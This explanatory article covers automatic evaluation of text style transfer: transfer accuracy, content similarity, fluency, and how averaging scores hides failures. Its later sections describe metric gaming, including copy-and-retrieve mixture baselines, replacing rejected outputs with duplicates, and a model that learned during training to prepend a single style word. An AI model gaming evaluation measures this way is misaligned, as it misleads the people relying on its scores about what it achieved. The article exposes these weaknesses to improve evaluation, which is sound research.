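# Metric gaming and degenerate outputs in the evaluation of text style transfer

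## The task and the three scores used to grade it

Text style transfer is the natural language processing task of rewriting a sentence in a different style while keeping its meaning. Researchers have worked on turning informal English into formal English, modern English into Shakespeare's, toxic comments into neutral ones, and medical jargon into plain words. Intended uses include writing assistants, chatbots that adjust their tone, and simpler versions of technical articles.

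Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, give a typical pair. The informal sentence is "Gotta see both sides of the story," and the human-written formal version is "You have to consider both sides of the story." The rewriter added the missing subject, replaced two casual words and kept the last five. Small edits like these are common. Of the rewrites they examined by hand, 46% changed capitalization, 40% changed punctuation and 47% rephrased something. A correct output can therefore look a lot like its input, which makes success hard to measure.

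With enough such pairs, style transfer would be ordinary machine translation, with informal English as the source and formal English as the target. But people almost never write the same thing in two styles, as *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) points out, and paying them to do it is expensive. Rao and Tetreault hired crowd workers to rewrite about 106,000 sentences and had four experts review the results and reject the bad ones. Even now, *RT-SFT* (Liu and Koehn, 2026) can list paired collections for only a handful of styles.

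Most systems learned from two unpaired sets of sentences, one per style. Some delete words typical of the first style and insert words typical of the second. Others train a network to remove whatever a style classifier can detect, then add the new style. A third group translates the sentence into a foreign language and back, which removes some of the original style. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Text Style Transfer* that most studies ignored the pairing in training even when they used a paired dataset. Without pairs, the system has no correct answers to learn from, and many styles have none for testing either, so automatic grading has to rely on indirect measures of quality.

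### Style, attribute and the datasets

Much of the early work changed sentiment, turning positive reviews into negative ones or the reverse. Hu and colleagues give the input "Everything is fresh and so delicious!" and one human answer, "Everything is stale and horrible." Both sentences are about the food, but they contradict each other. In *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) call this attribute transfer, because the rewrite changes a property that is part of the meaning. They reserve "style transfer" for changes of wording and syntax that keep roughly the same meaning, so that every good output is a paraphrase of its input. They concede that this distinction is contested, since some linguists hold that style and meaning cannot be separated. Hu and colleagues include sentiment on the practical ground that the same algorithms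 run on any dataset with two labels.

A formal rewrite should get the maximum score for preserved meaning if it is perfect, but even a perfect sentiment rewrite has to lose some meaning, and there is no agreed amount. If a system turns "fresh" into "stale", a plain similarity score drops, just as it does when the system turns "restaurant" into "cinema". Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, tried to solve this by masking sentiment words before comparing input and output. Agreement among their human raters then rose but stayed low, with Fleiss' kappa going from 0.173 to 0.297, where 1 is perfect agreement. Krishna and colleagues left sentiment out of their experiments, which is the cleaner fix but gives up the benchmark used in much of the older literature.

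That benchmark is Yelp, a collection of restaurant reviews sorted by star rating into about 382,000 positive and 252,000 negative texts. It has no training pairs.

The standard set for formality is GYAFC (Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus), which Rao and Tetreault built. It holds about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences from two sections of Yahoo Answers, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships, and every test sentence comes with four human rewrites. The Shakespeare set pairs lines from 16 plays with modern versions from a study-guide site. It is small and covers only one author. Hu and colleagues count 21,076 sentences on each side.

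Work on toxic text began with unpaired posts from Twitter and Reddit, which a classifier had sorted into offensive and inoffensive. Researchers later collected human rewrites that say the same thing politely. ParaDetox, released in 2022, is the main English set of these toxic-to-neutral pairs. Liu and Koehn train on 19,466 neutral sentences from it.

### How each score works

A good rewrite is in the new style, keeps the original meaning, and reads as though a person wrote it. Mir and colleagues argue that an evaluation needs to measure all three, because a system can do well on two and still be useless. The output of a model that mostly reproduces its input will preserve the content and read naturally, but the style will hardly change. A model that changes the sentiment but also swaps the place names has failed to preserve the content.

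Transfer accuracy (ACC) answers the question about style. A researcher trains a classifier on labelled sentences from both styles, runs it over the system's outputs and reports the share that lands in the target style:

ACC = (outputs that the classifier assigns to the target style) / (all outputs)

Papers on removing toxicity call the same quantity STA. Its reliability depends on how accurate the classifier is. The one that Hu and colleagues trained correctly labelled 97.2% of held-out Yelp sentences but only 83.4% of those from GYAFC, and the four human rewrites of the GYAFC test set had an average accuracy of 78.1%. Larger networks are more accurate. Krishna and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a large pretrained language model, which reached 94.8% on formality and 90.4% on Shakespeare, compared with 92.4% and 83.5% for a small convolutional network.

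Even a better classifier is limited by the labels it was trained on. In *Casual as an Anchor*, Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional formality classifier over the roughly 100,000 sentences that GYAFC labels formal, and it classified 91.1% of them as formal. They then had the language model GPT-4o judge a sample of 1,000 by a stricter definition, under which formal text hedges, turns verbs into nouns and uses the passive. Only 98 passed. This definition is very demanding. It treats addressing the reader as "you" as a mark of casual writing, so "You have to consider both sides of the story" would probably fail, though few people would call that a bad rewrite. But GYAFC's rewrites are also about neutral on average in the figures that Rao and Tetreault report. On a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), the inputs average −1.06 and the rewrites 0.12. High accuracy on GYAFC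 therefore means that the outputs resemble what its crowd workers wrote, but does not establish that they are formal in any stronger sense. A yes-or-no classifier is poorly suited to measuring that. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) recommends predicting a degree of formality instead, since human raters also think in degrees.

Content preservation (SIM) has the largest choice of measures. The oldest is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts shared word sequences:

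BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's words that also occur in the comparison text, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP penalizes outputs shorter than the comparison text and equals 1 otherwise. Reference BLEU compares the output with a human rewrite, and source BLEU compares it with the input. Researchers use source BLEU where no human rewrite exists.

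The formal sentence about the story shows the problem with the second version. Ignoring punctuation and capitals, it shares 5 of 9 words, 4 of 8 pairs, 3 of 7 triples and 2 of 6 quadruples with its input. That gives it a score of about 45 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, while an exact copy of the input scores 100. Mir and colleagues make the more general complaint that style transfer has to change words, and BLEU penalises those changes.

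Embedding similarity tries to look past the words. A neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

How well cosine similarity works depends heavily on the network that produces the embeddings. With the embeddings that Hu and colleagues used, every system they ran on GYAFC scored between 0.881 and 0.951. The lowest score belonged to UST, a system that swaps style words, whose outputs had almost nothing in common with the inputs (a source BLEU of 0.5 out of 100). Because even outputs like these score about 0.88, Hu and colleagues left cosine similarity out of their overall averages. Krishna and colleagues use embeddings from a model that does well on standard tests of sentence similarity and gives unrelated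 sentences far lower scores.

BERTScore works word by word. The language model BERT assigns every word a vector that depends on the sentence around it. Each word yⱼ of the output is matched with its most similar word xᵢ in the comparison text, and the average of these similarities is the precision P:

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Matching in the other direction gives the recall R, and P and R are usually combined as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). "Consider" gets credit for being close to "see", while BLEU would count it as a miss.

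None of these measures accounts for which change the user asked for. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) observe in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that similarity to the input therefore tends to fall as the shift in style grows, even when the content is preserved. Comparing the output with a human rewrite helps, but a sentence has many good rewrites, and a correct output may not resemble the one used for comparison.

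Fluency (FL) has two common measures. Perplexity asks how surprising a language model finds the text. For an output of T words,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. A perplexity of 24 means, roughly, that the model was as unsure at each step as if it had been choosing among 24 equally likely words. Lower is supposed to be better, but predictable text and good text are different things. Krishna and colleagues object that perplexity has no upper limit and that unnatural strings of common words get low values. The results of Hu and colleagues contain a striking case: UST, the system that had lost nearly all of its input, had a perplexity of 28 on GYAFC, while one set of human rewrites had 80. By this measure the machine was far more fluent than the person. *Please Make it Sound like Human*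 (2026), a study of rewriting AI-generated text so that it reads as human, accordingly treats perplexities far below the human value as a possible sign of bland text.

The alternative is an acceptability classifier. Krishna and colleagues trained one on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, and defined fluency as the share of outputs it accepts. It accepted 89.7% of the human formal rewrites, but only 48.2% of James Joyce's original sentences and 40.2% of Romantic poetry. For literary styles, a low score may therefore reflect the classifier's flaws more than the system's.

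### Which measures researchers used, and use now

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 earlier papers on style transfer. Fourteen of them measured accuracy with a one-layer convolutional network, a light classifier that was already dated by 2020. Fifteen measured content with n-gram overlap metrics such as BLEU. Only 10 measured fluency automatically, and 9 of these used perplexity. Seventeen of the 23 also used human raters, so most did not rely on automatic scores alone.

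These practices continued after the survey. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found automatic scores for style in 77, for content in 66 and for fluency in 45. Forty of those 45 used perplexity. The two most popular style classifiers were still lightweight models, TextCNN and fastText. BLEU scores also vary with settings such as the number of references and how the text is split into words. Ostheimer and colleagues found no paper that reported these settings in full, so two papers that report BLEU may have computed it differently.

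Those counts are out of date, at least for the classifiers, because recent papers mostly fine-tune BERT or RoBERTa to judge style. For content, Pauli and colleagues find that BLEU is still widely used, alongside BERTScore, cosine similarity and METEOR, which measures overlap as BLEU does but also accepts synonyms. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) grades GYAFC outputs with a yes-or-no formality classifier, a model built to judge whether the meaning is preserved, embedding similarity and METEOR. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate fluency and three people judge meaning. Liu and Koehn are among those who use more traditional scores, mainly a BERT classifier trained for each style and BLEU against human rewrites, with no separate score for fluency.

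### Metric gaming and degenerate outputs

Metric gaming means obtaining high scores on these measures without performing the intended rewrite. A researcher can build a cheat on purpose to expose a weak measure, but a system can also learn much the same behaviour without anyone intending it, because its training rewarded it. A degenerate output is a single sentence that satisfies one or more of the measures but is not a rewrite of the input in the target style. Krishna and colleagues imagine a Shakespeare system that answers every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?", which is fluent and Shakespearean. Pauli and colleagues cite another trick from the literature, which keeps the whole input and adds a few words typical of the target style.

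The table applies four such strategies to "Gotta see both sides of the story", with formal English as the target, and includes the human rewrite for comparison. The verdicts are what we would expect from each measure's design, and the numbers in brackets are source BLEU.

| Strategy | Output | ACC | SIM | FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrite | You have to consider both sides of the story. | pass | pass (45) | pass |
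| Exact copy | Gotta see both sides of the story. | fail | pass (100) | pass |
| Fixed formal sentence | I would be grateful for your assistance. | pass | fail (0) | pass |
| Unrelated sentence retrieved from the formal side of GYAFC | However, I do believe it to be punk. | pass | fail (0) | pass |
| Input with style words added | Furthermore, moreover, gotta see both sides of the story. | probably pass | pass (73) | doubtful |

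The copy, the fixed sentence and the retrieved sentence each clearly fail one measure, so checking all three scores for the same sentence will catch them. Added style words are harder to catch because they may well satisfy the classifier, and they score much higher than the human rewrite on source BLEU. That leaves the fluency check, which 13 of the 23 papers in the 2020 survey did not run.

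## How averaging lets failures hide

Looking at all three scores for the same sentence catches a copied input or an unrelated reply. But researchers usually average accuracy, similarity and fluency separately over the whole test set and publish the three averages. Anyone comparing two systems then has to combine these averages to decide which is better. Whether the scores are combined before or after averaging matters a great deal.

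Suppose two systems are each given ten informal sentences to make formal. The first rewrites five perfectly, but for the other five it produces fluent, informal sentences unrelated to the input. The second copies five inputs unchanged and produces unrelated formal sentences for the other five. If every measure scores each output as 1 or 0, both systems average 0.5 for accuracy, 0.5 for similarity and 1 for fluency, although the first succeeded on five sentences and the second on none. No formula that uses only these three averages can distinguish the two systems.

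### Two orders of operation

Corpus-level aggregation averages each measure over the test set and then combines the averages, usually with a geometric mean:

GM = (ACC × SIM × FL)^(1/3)

Both systems in the example get 0.63. Sentence-level aggregation multiplies the measures for each sentence and averages afterwards. Krishna and colleagues proposed the version now known as J:

J = (1/N) Σₓ ACC(x) × SIM(x) × FL(x)

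Here N is the number of test sentences. ACC(x) and FL(x) are 1 if output x passes the style and fluency classifiers, respectively, and 0 if it doesn't, while SIM(x) can take any value from 0 to 1. The half-competent system gets a J of 0.5. The cheating system gets 0 because each of its outputs scores 0 on at least one of the three measures, which makes the product 0.

For two measures, a standard identity gives the exact difference between the two orders:

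average of (ACC × SIM) = (average ACC) × (average SIM) + covariance

Covariance is positive when sentences that score well on one measure tend to score well on the other, and negative when they tend to score badly on it. In the example, the product of the averages is 0.25 for both systems. Adding the covariance gives the average of the per-sentence products, which is 0.5 for the half-competent system (covariance +0.25) and 0 for the cheat (covariance −0.25). Corpus-level aggregation drops the covariance term, so a system can get its accuracy from one group of sentences and its similarity from another. Fluency adds more terms of the same kind.

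### The mixture baseline

Krishna and colleagues built such a cheat and compared it with real systems. It copies the input with probability p and otherwise outputs a random sentence from the target-style corpus. They tuned p on validation data, choosing 0.4 for formality and 0.5 for Shakespeare.

The paper compared STRAP, the paraphrasing system it introduced, with UNMT, which treats style transfer as machine translation without paired data, and DLSM (deep latent sequence model), then the best published system on both datasets. The table gives all three systems' results on GYAFC.

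| System | ACC | SIM | FL | Geometric mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy baseline | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Mixture baseline | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human rewrites | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

SIM in this table compares outputs with the human rewrites, so copying the input scores 80.1 rather than 100, and the human rewrites automatically score 100.

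The mixture has a higher geometric mean than both earlier systems, though the margins of 0.2 and 0.4 points are too small to call it better. But a program that never rewrites a sentence shouldn't be level with the state of the art. The result is less dramatic on Shakespeare, where the mixture gets 51.6, above UNMT (50.8) but below DLSM (53.5). J separates the mixture from both systems on both datasets. On Shakespeare, its J is 4.1, against 14.6 for UNMT and 16.3 for DLSM.

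On formality transfer, the problem is worse with the older similarity measure. When Krishna and colleagues replaced their embedding-based SIM with BLEU against the human rewrites, the mixture's geometric mean was 44.4, higher than UNMT's 39.7 and DLSM's 42.6. The trick has since become a common cautionary example, and *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) cites random target-style sentences as a way to inflate style accuracy.

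### Rebuilding the result from its parts

The following figures for what happened within the mixture are calculated from the averages in Krishna and colleagues' table. The paper does not report them.

With p = 0.4, copied inputs make up 40% of the mixture's outputs and retrieved sentences the other 60%. If r is the accuracy of the retrieved sentences, then

0.4 × 5.2 + 0.6 × r = 58.9

and r is about 94.7. The same sum for the other measures gives the retrieved sentences a similarity of about 11.4 and a fluency of about 89.6. These are believable numbers. The retrieved sentences are genuine formal text, and the style classifier had a test accuracy of 94.8%.

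For any other p, the mixture's averages are then

- ACC = 5.2p + 94.7(1 − p)
- SIM = 80.1p + 11.4(1 − p)
- FL = 88.4p + 89.6(1 − p)

Pure retrieval (p = 0) has a geometric mean of about 45.9, and pure copying (p = 1) has 33.3. Between them, the geometric mean peaks at about 59.0 when p is close to 0.45. Any p from roughly 0.38 to 0.51 beats UNMT, so the cheat needs very little tuning. On Shakespeare, the same reconstruction peaks at about 51.7, so no choice of p would have matched DLSM.

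Mixing copied and retrieved outputs gives a higher geometric mean than using either alone, even though no individual output improves. The geometric mean penalizes a very low score on any one measure, so it penalizes pure copying for low accuracy and pure retrieval for low similarity. Mixing them raises the lowest average in each case. Accuracy rises from 5.2 to 58.9 compared with copying, and similarity rises from 11.4 to 38.9 compared with retrieval.

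J has no such hump. Because it is an average over sentences, the J of a random mixture is, apart from sampling noise, the weighted average of the J of its parts. Copying has a published J of 4.2. For the retrieved sentences, multiplying the three implied scores gives 0.947 × 0.114 × 0.896, or about 9.7 on the scale of 0 to 100. This assumes that the three measures are unrelated within the retrieved group. The prediction for the mixture is therefore

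0.4 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 9.7 ≈ 7.5

and the reported value is 7.3. A blend of two bad strategies can't score higher than the better of the two.

The mixture's average accuracy times its average similarity is 0.229. The implied covariance between accuracy and similarity is about −0.148, which leaves 0.082. Nearly two thirds of the apparent success came from multiplying the accuracy of one set of sentences by the similarity of another.

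Real systems don't necessarily show this pattern. The product of UNMT's three averages is 20.2, almost the same as its J of 20.0. For DLSM, the product is 20.0 and J is 18.6. The mixture's averages multiply to 20.4, but its J is only 7.3. Comparing the product with J is a quick check on any new result, because a product far above J means that different sentences are passing different measures.

### Other ways to combine the scores

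In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, only 5 of 23 papers combined the measures. Three of those scored each sentence first and reported an absolute result, all using human ratings. One of the three, *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019), counts an output as successful only if raters give it at least 4 out of 5 for each of style, content and fluency. Four other papers asked people which of two outputs was better overall. Averaging can't distort those judgments, but they don't provide a score that later papers can compare with.

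For their automatic scores, Luo and colleagues went back to corpus averages, combining accuracy and reference BLEU with a geometric and a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean penalizes lopsided results much more. On Yelp, a system that retrieves a similar sentence in the target style had an accuracy of 96.0 and a BLEU of 2.9, which gives a geometric mean of 16.7 and a harmonic mean of 5.7. The mixture baseline works because its scores aren't lopsided. The next table applies three kinds of mean to the published GYAFC averages and adds J for comparison.

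| Combination | Mixture | UNMT | DLSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 62.3 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| Geometric mean | 58.9 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 55.7 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| J | 7.3 | 20.0 | 18.6 |

The harmonic mean ranks the mixture last, but by less than two points, and retuning p to about 0.48 would cut its gap to UNMT to one point. The arithmetic mean is worse, because even pure retrieval, at about 65, would beat both trained systems.

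Pang and Gimpel (2018), in *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, tried to learn the combination from people. They showed annotators 300 pairs of outputs, asked which of each pair was better, and fitted four thresholds to the answers:

GM = ( [100·Acc − 63]₊ × [100·Sim − 71]₊ × min{[97 − PP]₊, [PP + 37]₊} )^(1/3)

The bracket [z]₊ equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a score below its threshold makes the whole product 0. The last factor is largest when perplexity (PP) is 30 and shrinks on both sides, so unusually predictable text loses points too. The formula agreed with human preferences on 258 of 300 pairs, or 86%. If it was fitted to those same pairs, its agreement on new ones would probably be lower.

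The formula is defined for a single sentence, but Pang and Gimpel's published scores for whole systems match what it gives for corpus averages. Their baseline on Yelp has an accuracy of 0.818, a similarity of 0.719 and a perplexity of 37.3. Plugging these in gives the cube root of 18.8 × 0.9 × 59.7, which is 10.0, the published value. In practice, the metric can therefore hide the same failures as the plain geometric mean.

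The thresholds make cheating harder. On Yelp, copied inputs have an accuracy of 2.4% and the classifier is right about 97.4% of real reviews, so a mixture that copies more than about 36% of its inputs falls below the 63% accuracy threshold and scores zero. The score of a mixture with fewer copies depends on the similarity of random reviews, which the paper doesn't report. It does list a similarity of 0.65 for an early output, "the food is the best and the food is the", whose input was a complaint about a host who walked off without a word. If random positive reviews also averaged 0.65, a mixture that copied 27% of its inputs would score about 12, which is above the baseline but below all seven of the improved models, which range from 14.2 to 22.8.

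Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, calls the plain geometric mean arbitrary for a different reason. The mean gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, but accuracy might vary between 0.4 and 0.6 on one dataset and between 0.8 and 0.9 on another. Pang suggests learned thresholds, exponents that weight the measures, or a small neural network, preferably fitted to each dataset separately. These are reasonable ways to decide how much each measure should count, but they only help against mixing if researchers apply the fitted function to each sentence before averaging.

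### Averages in recent work

Corpus-level combinations are still in use. *Policy Learning with a Natural Language Action Space* (2025) reports geometric and harmonic means of three averages, one of which is the fraction of outputs that a classifier assigns to the desired class.

Authorship transfer, which rewrites a text in the style of a particular person, has a more elaborate version called JOINT. *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* (2022) introduced it and cites Krishna and colleagues as precedent for the geometric mean, which is a little ironic given what they had to say about it. The paper does warn that JOINT is no definitive measure of quality. Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *HyperStyler*, still rank systems by it:

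JOINT = √( √(AWAY × TOWARDS) × SIM )

An authorship model turns a set of 16 outputs into a single embedding. AWAY is how far this embedding has moved from the source author, as a share of the distance between the source and target authors, and TOWARDS is how much closer it has come to the target author. Both style scores therefore describe the whole set. SIM is average similarity to the input, rescaled so that the target author's own unrelated posts would score 0. No individual post has to reach a minimum on any of the three metrics.

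Suppose a system returned eight posts unchanged and replaced the other eight with real posts by the target author. If the embedding of this set lay halfway between those of the source and target authors, the formulas would give an AWAY of about 0.27, a TOWARDS of about 0.73 and a SIM of about 0.5, for a JOINT of about 0.47. On Reddit posts, HyperStyler gets 0.418, or 0.485 when it generates several candidates and keeps the best, and GPT-5.4 gets 0.359. The embedding of a real mixture may not lie exactly halfway, and Shin and colleagues also had people judge individual outputs. But given these scores, their main comparison should include a mixture baseline, which it lacks.

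### What J leaves open

J fixes the order of operations by multiplying the three scores for each sentence before averaging across sentences. It still depends on the three underlying measures, and multiplying them introduces some new problems.

The yes-or-no decisions are crude because an output that the style classifier considers 51% likely to be formal counts in full, while one at 49% counts for nothing. The two classifiers' mistakes also accumulate. On GYAFC, the human rewrites lose 6.7 points to the style classifier and 10.3 to the fluency classifier, so their J is only 83.8 even though their similarity is 100 by construction. On Shakespeare, their J is 70.5. The fluency classifier also rejects many of James Joyce's original sentences, so even a flawless imitation of Joyce would lose points. Comparing J across styles is therefore a bad idea unless the human scores are reported too.

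At the other end of the scale, useless output can still get a J above zero because SIM gives partial credit. A random formal sentence with a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.11 if it passes the two classifiers. Krishna and colleagues also scored ten earlier systems on the Family & Relationships part of GYAFC, and the mixture's J of 8.5 was higher than that of eight of them. Fluency explains most of this. The mixture consists of sentences that people wrote, and 91.5% of them passed the fluency check, compared with between 8.0% and 62.1% of the outputs from the eight systems it beat. With fluency left out of the product, the mixture beat only two of the ten. The eight systems were bad, but a J below about 10 on this data is no evidence that a system can transfer style.

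One remedy is to stop giving partial credit. *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (Krishna, Nathani and colleagues, 2021) counts similarity as 1 if an embedding score exceeds 0.75 and as 0 otherwise. It replaces fluency with a check that the output is still in the same language as the input. Every factor is 0 or 1, so the average is the share of outputs that pass every check. The threshold also rejects good rewrites, since only about 73% of the pairs that people had labelled as paraphrases scored above it.

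A trained system in the paper's results also has a milder form of the mixture's problem. The Universal Rewriter, an earlier multilingual model, copied about 45% of its Hindi inputs word for word. Its three averages multiply to 38.1, but only 30.4% of its outputs passed all three checks at once. For the best new model, which copied 4.4%, the figures are 78.2 and 78.1. The paper reports the copy rate separately, which makes the reason for such a gap obvious.

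The choice of accuracy measure matters even more. The score of 78.1 uses relative accuracy, which counts any output the classifier rates as more formal than the input. When the classifier has to rate the output as formal outright, the same model's score drops to 27.5. Making a sentence slightly more formal is much easier than making it formal, and without a fluency check the result doesn't have to be grammatical.

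Sentence-level products have become common in detoxification. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes how the 2025 TextDetox competition multiplied its three scores for each output. But a product is low only if the output fails at least one of its factors. An input with a few formal words added to the front may pass all three, and a system that did this to every input would then get a high J.

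## Trivial systems and edited outputs built to expose the metrics

The easiest way to game the metrics is to return every input unchanged. A style classifier detects this, but reference BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human rewrite, does not. Pang and Gimpel reported the problem in 2018, and Pang began a critique of the field with it a year later.

### Copying the input

For *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), Li, Jia and colleagues paid crowd workers to flip the sentiment of 1,000 Yelp sentences, half positive and half negative. Pang compared these rewrites with the outputs of published systems and with the unedited inputs. Where a system appears twice in the table, the rows come from different stopping points in its training.

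| System | Reference BLEU | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 4.9 | 81.8 |
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | 6.8 | 76.5 |
| Multi-decoder | 7.6 | 79.2 |
| Multi-decoder | 11.2 | 52.5 |
| Style embedding | 15.4 | 9.5 |
| Template | 18.0 | 86.7 |
| Delete and retrieve | 12.6 | 90.9 |
| Language model as discriminator | 13.4 | 85.4 |
| Language model plus classifier | 22.3 | 90.0 |
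| Autoencoder with extra losses | 22.5 | 84.3 |
| Autoencoder with extra losses | 16.3 | 89.7 |
| Untransferred input | 31.4 | 2.4 |

Copying the input scores almost 9 BLEU points higher than the best system. The accuracies come from several classifiers, but the choice of classifier would not explain a figure as low as 2.4%.

Pang suggests that either the systems of the time had not yet surpassed copying, or BLEU alone is a poor measure of style transfer, though perhaps still a good one for content. The second explanation is much more convincing, because a program that almost never changes the sentiment isn't better at sentiment transfer. Also, for each of the three systems that appear twice, the version with the lower accuracy has the higher BLEU, so a developer could raise the score just by stopping training at a point where the system changes less.

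Much of this is because Li and colleagues asked the crowd workers to edit each sentence. The workers kept 61% of the words that the system had marked as content. The correct answer is often the input with a few words replaced, so the input itself matches it closely.

How much copying pays depends on the dataset. Cao, Shui and colleagues (2020), in *Expertise Style Transfer*, calculated the BLEU between paired sentences in several collections, which is roughly what a copy would score against those references. It was 44.5 for Amazon product reviews, 24.8 for Yelp, about 16 to 17 for the two parts of GYAFC and 14.0 for their own medical texts. (Their Yelp figure is lower than Pang's, presumably because of different BLEU settings.)

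Collecting more human rewrites makes BLEU fairer to good outputs, but it also gives a copied input more chances to match. *IMaT* (2019) added four rewrites for each Yelp test sentence and found that one person's version, scored against the other four, averaged only 52.6. Two of its examples, "i will definitely not return often!" and "I won't be returning any time soon," are both acceptable but have a BLEU of 0 against each other. On GYAFC, with four references per sentence, Krishna and colleagues measured a BLEU of 41.8 for copied inputs, against 28.8 for their own system STRAP and 18.5 for DLSM. On the Family & Relationships part of the data, however, copying scored 32.6 and three of the ten earlier systems did better, the best of them with 45.0.

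This matters more because some researchers use reference BLEU to score overall quality, not only content. Of the 23 formality papers that *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* reviewed, nine did so, and four of those nine reported no other automatic score. Such BLEU scores are hard to interpret without the score of an unchanged copy of the input for comparison.

### Replacing failures with duplicates

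In *Style Transfer for Texts*, Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) edited the outputs of trained systems, also on Yelp.

1. Run a style classifier over the system's outputs for a batch of test sentences.
2. Pick out the outputs that the classifier rejects.
3. For each one, search the accepted outputs in the same batch for the sentence with the highest BLEU against the input.
4. Put a duplicate of that sentence in place of the rejected output.

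A system might fail to make "their burgers were really juicy" negative. The same batch might contain "their sandwiches were really bland," a real output from the paper, written for a review of some tasty sandwiches. This sentence replaces the failed output because it shares three of its five words with the burger review and the classifier accepts it as negative. Accuracy goes up, even though the output is now about sandwiches instead of burgers.

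Tikhonov and colleagues divided the rejected outputs into ten equal groups and replaced one group at a time until accuracy reached 100%. Source BLEU, which measures overlap with the input, stayed within its error margins, while reference BLEU rose. The results were similar for all four architectures they tried. Troiano and colleagues later described the replacements as boosting both accuracy and BLEU, but this is true only of reference BLEU.

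The 100% figure assumes that the classifier used for the replacements also does the grading. A separately trained classifier would reject a few of the duplicates. But two classifiers with about 97% accuracy on Yelp mostly agree, so keeping the grading classifier secret would not help much.

Tikhonov and colleagues retrained each model from scratch five times and found that accuracy could change by up to 5 percentage points and source BLEU by up to 8 points. They attribute part of this variation to random sampling inside the models. The error margins of several systems overlapped, so a lead of a point or two from a single training run is not evidence that one method is better. In Pang's table, the best trained system leads the next by only 0.2 points of reference BLEU, which would have to be remarkably stable across runs for that lead to mean anything. Variation this large can also hide metric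 gaming that shifts source BLEU only slightly.

They advised continuing to collect human rewrites and combining accuracy and source BLEU with reference BLEU. This fits badly with their own experiment, in which reference BLEU improved when they replaced attempted rewrites with sentences written for other inputs. They concede in their conclusion that reference BLEU can be manipulated. In its favour, they note that it tended to change monotonically, but it rose steadily as they made those replacements.

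Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that reference BLEU may change so steadily because it reflects both style and meaning. That could also explain why it rose. Source BLEU barely moved, so the new matches with the references were probably sentiment words, which accepted sentences contain and rejected ones often lack. The higher score was right in the narrow sense that the duplicates did have the correct sentiment. But on Yelp, copies get the highest reference BLEU, although they have the right content and the wrong sentiment. Reference BLEU is therefore useful as an additional measure of content, but it is unsafe to use as the deciding measure.

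The duplicates raise J, which multiplies the three scores for each sentence. A rejected output has an accuracy of 0 and so adds nothing to J, while its replacement has an accuracy of 1, so its similarity counts towards J. If 150 of 1,000 outputs are fluent duplicates with an average similarity of 0.4, they add 0.06 to J. A minimum similarity, like the cut-off of 0.75 in the multilingual work described earlier, would remove most of this gain. An even simpler check is to count how many outputs occur more than once. Some short reviews will repeat naturally, but the number shouldn't be much higher than for the inputs.

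### Adding style words to the input

Cao and colleagues state that putting style-related words before an otherwise unchanged input produces misleadingly high scores for accuracy, similarity and fluency at the same time. Their evidence is a few sentences about one model.

The data came from the Merck Manuals, medical reference works with one version for professionals and another for patients. Doctors matched 675 passages by meaning for testing. ControlledGen, one of the existing systems that Cao and colleagues tried, mostly copied its inputs. They added a network that encoded definitions of the medical terms, hoping the system would learn to explain them. Accuracy rose above 90%, with a BLEU of around 20, but the model had learned to add "doctors" to layman sentences and "eg" to expert ones while leaving almost everything else unchanged.

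Without the definitions, ControlledGen's accuracy was 11.7% when writing for patients and 6.2% when writing for professionals, compared with 93.6% and 88.2% for the human-written versions. About one word per sentence was enough to close nearly all of that gap. The classifier was fastText, which relies mostly on which words occur, so one very typical word could determine its prediction.

The rest of the claim is less well supported. Cao and colleagues give no perplexity for this model, so they don't show that it passed the fluency measure. They also don't say whether the BLEU of 20 was computed against the source or the reference, and it would be odd for either. An input with one word added should have a source BLEU near 90, as the original ControlledGen did (88.6 and 93.1), and a reference BLEU close to the 14 that an exact copy gets. The model also arrived at this cheat in training rather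 than by anyone's design. The general warning is still sound, because it follows from how the measures work.

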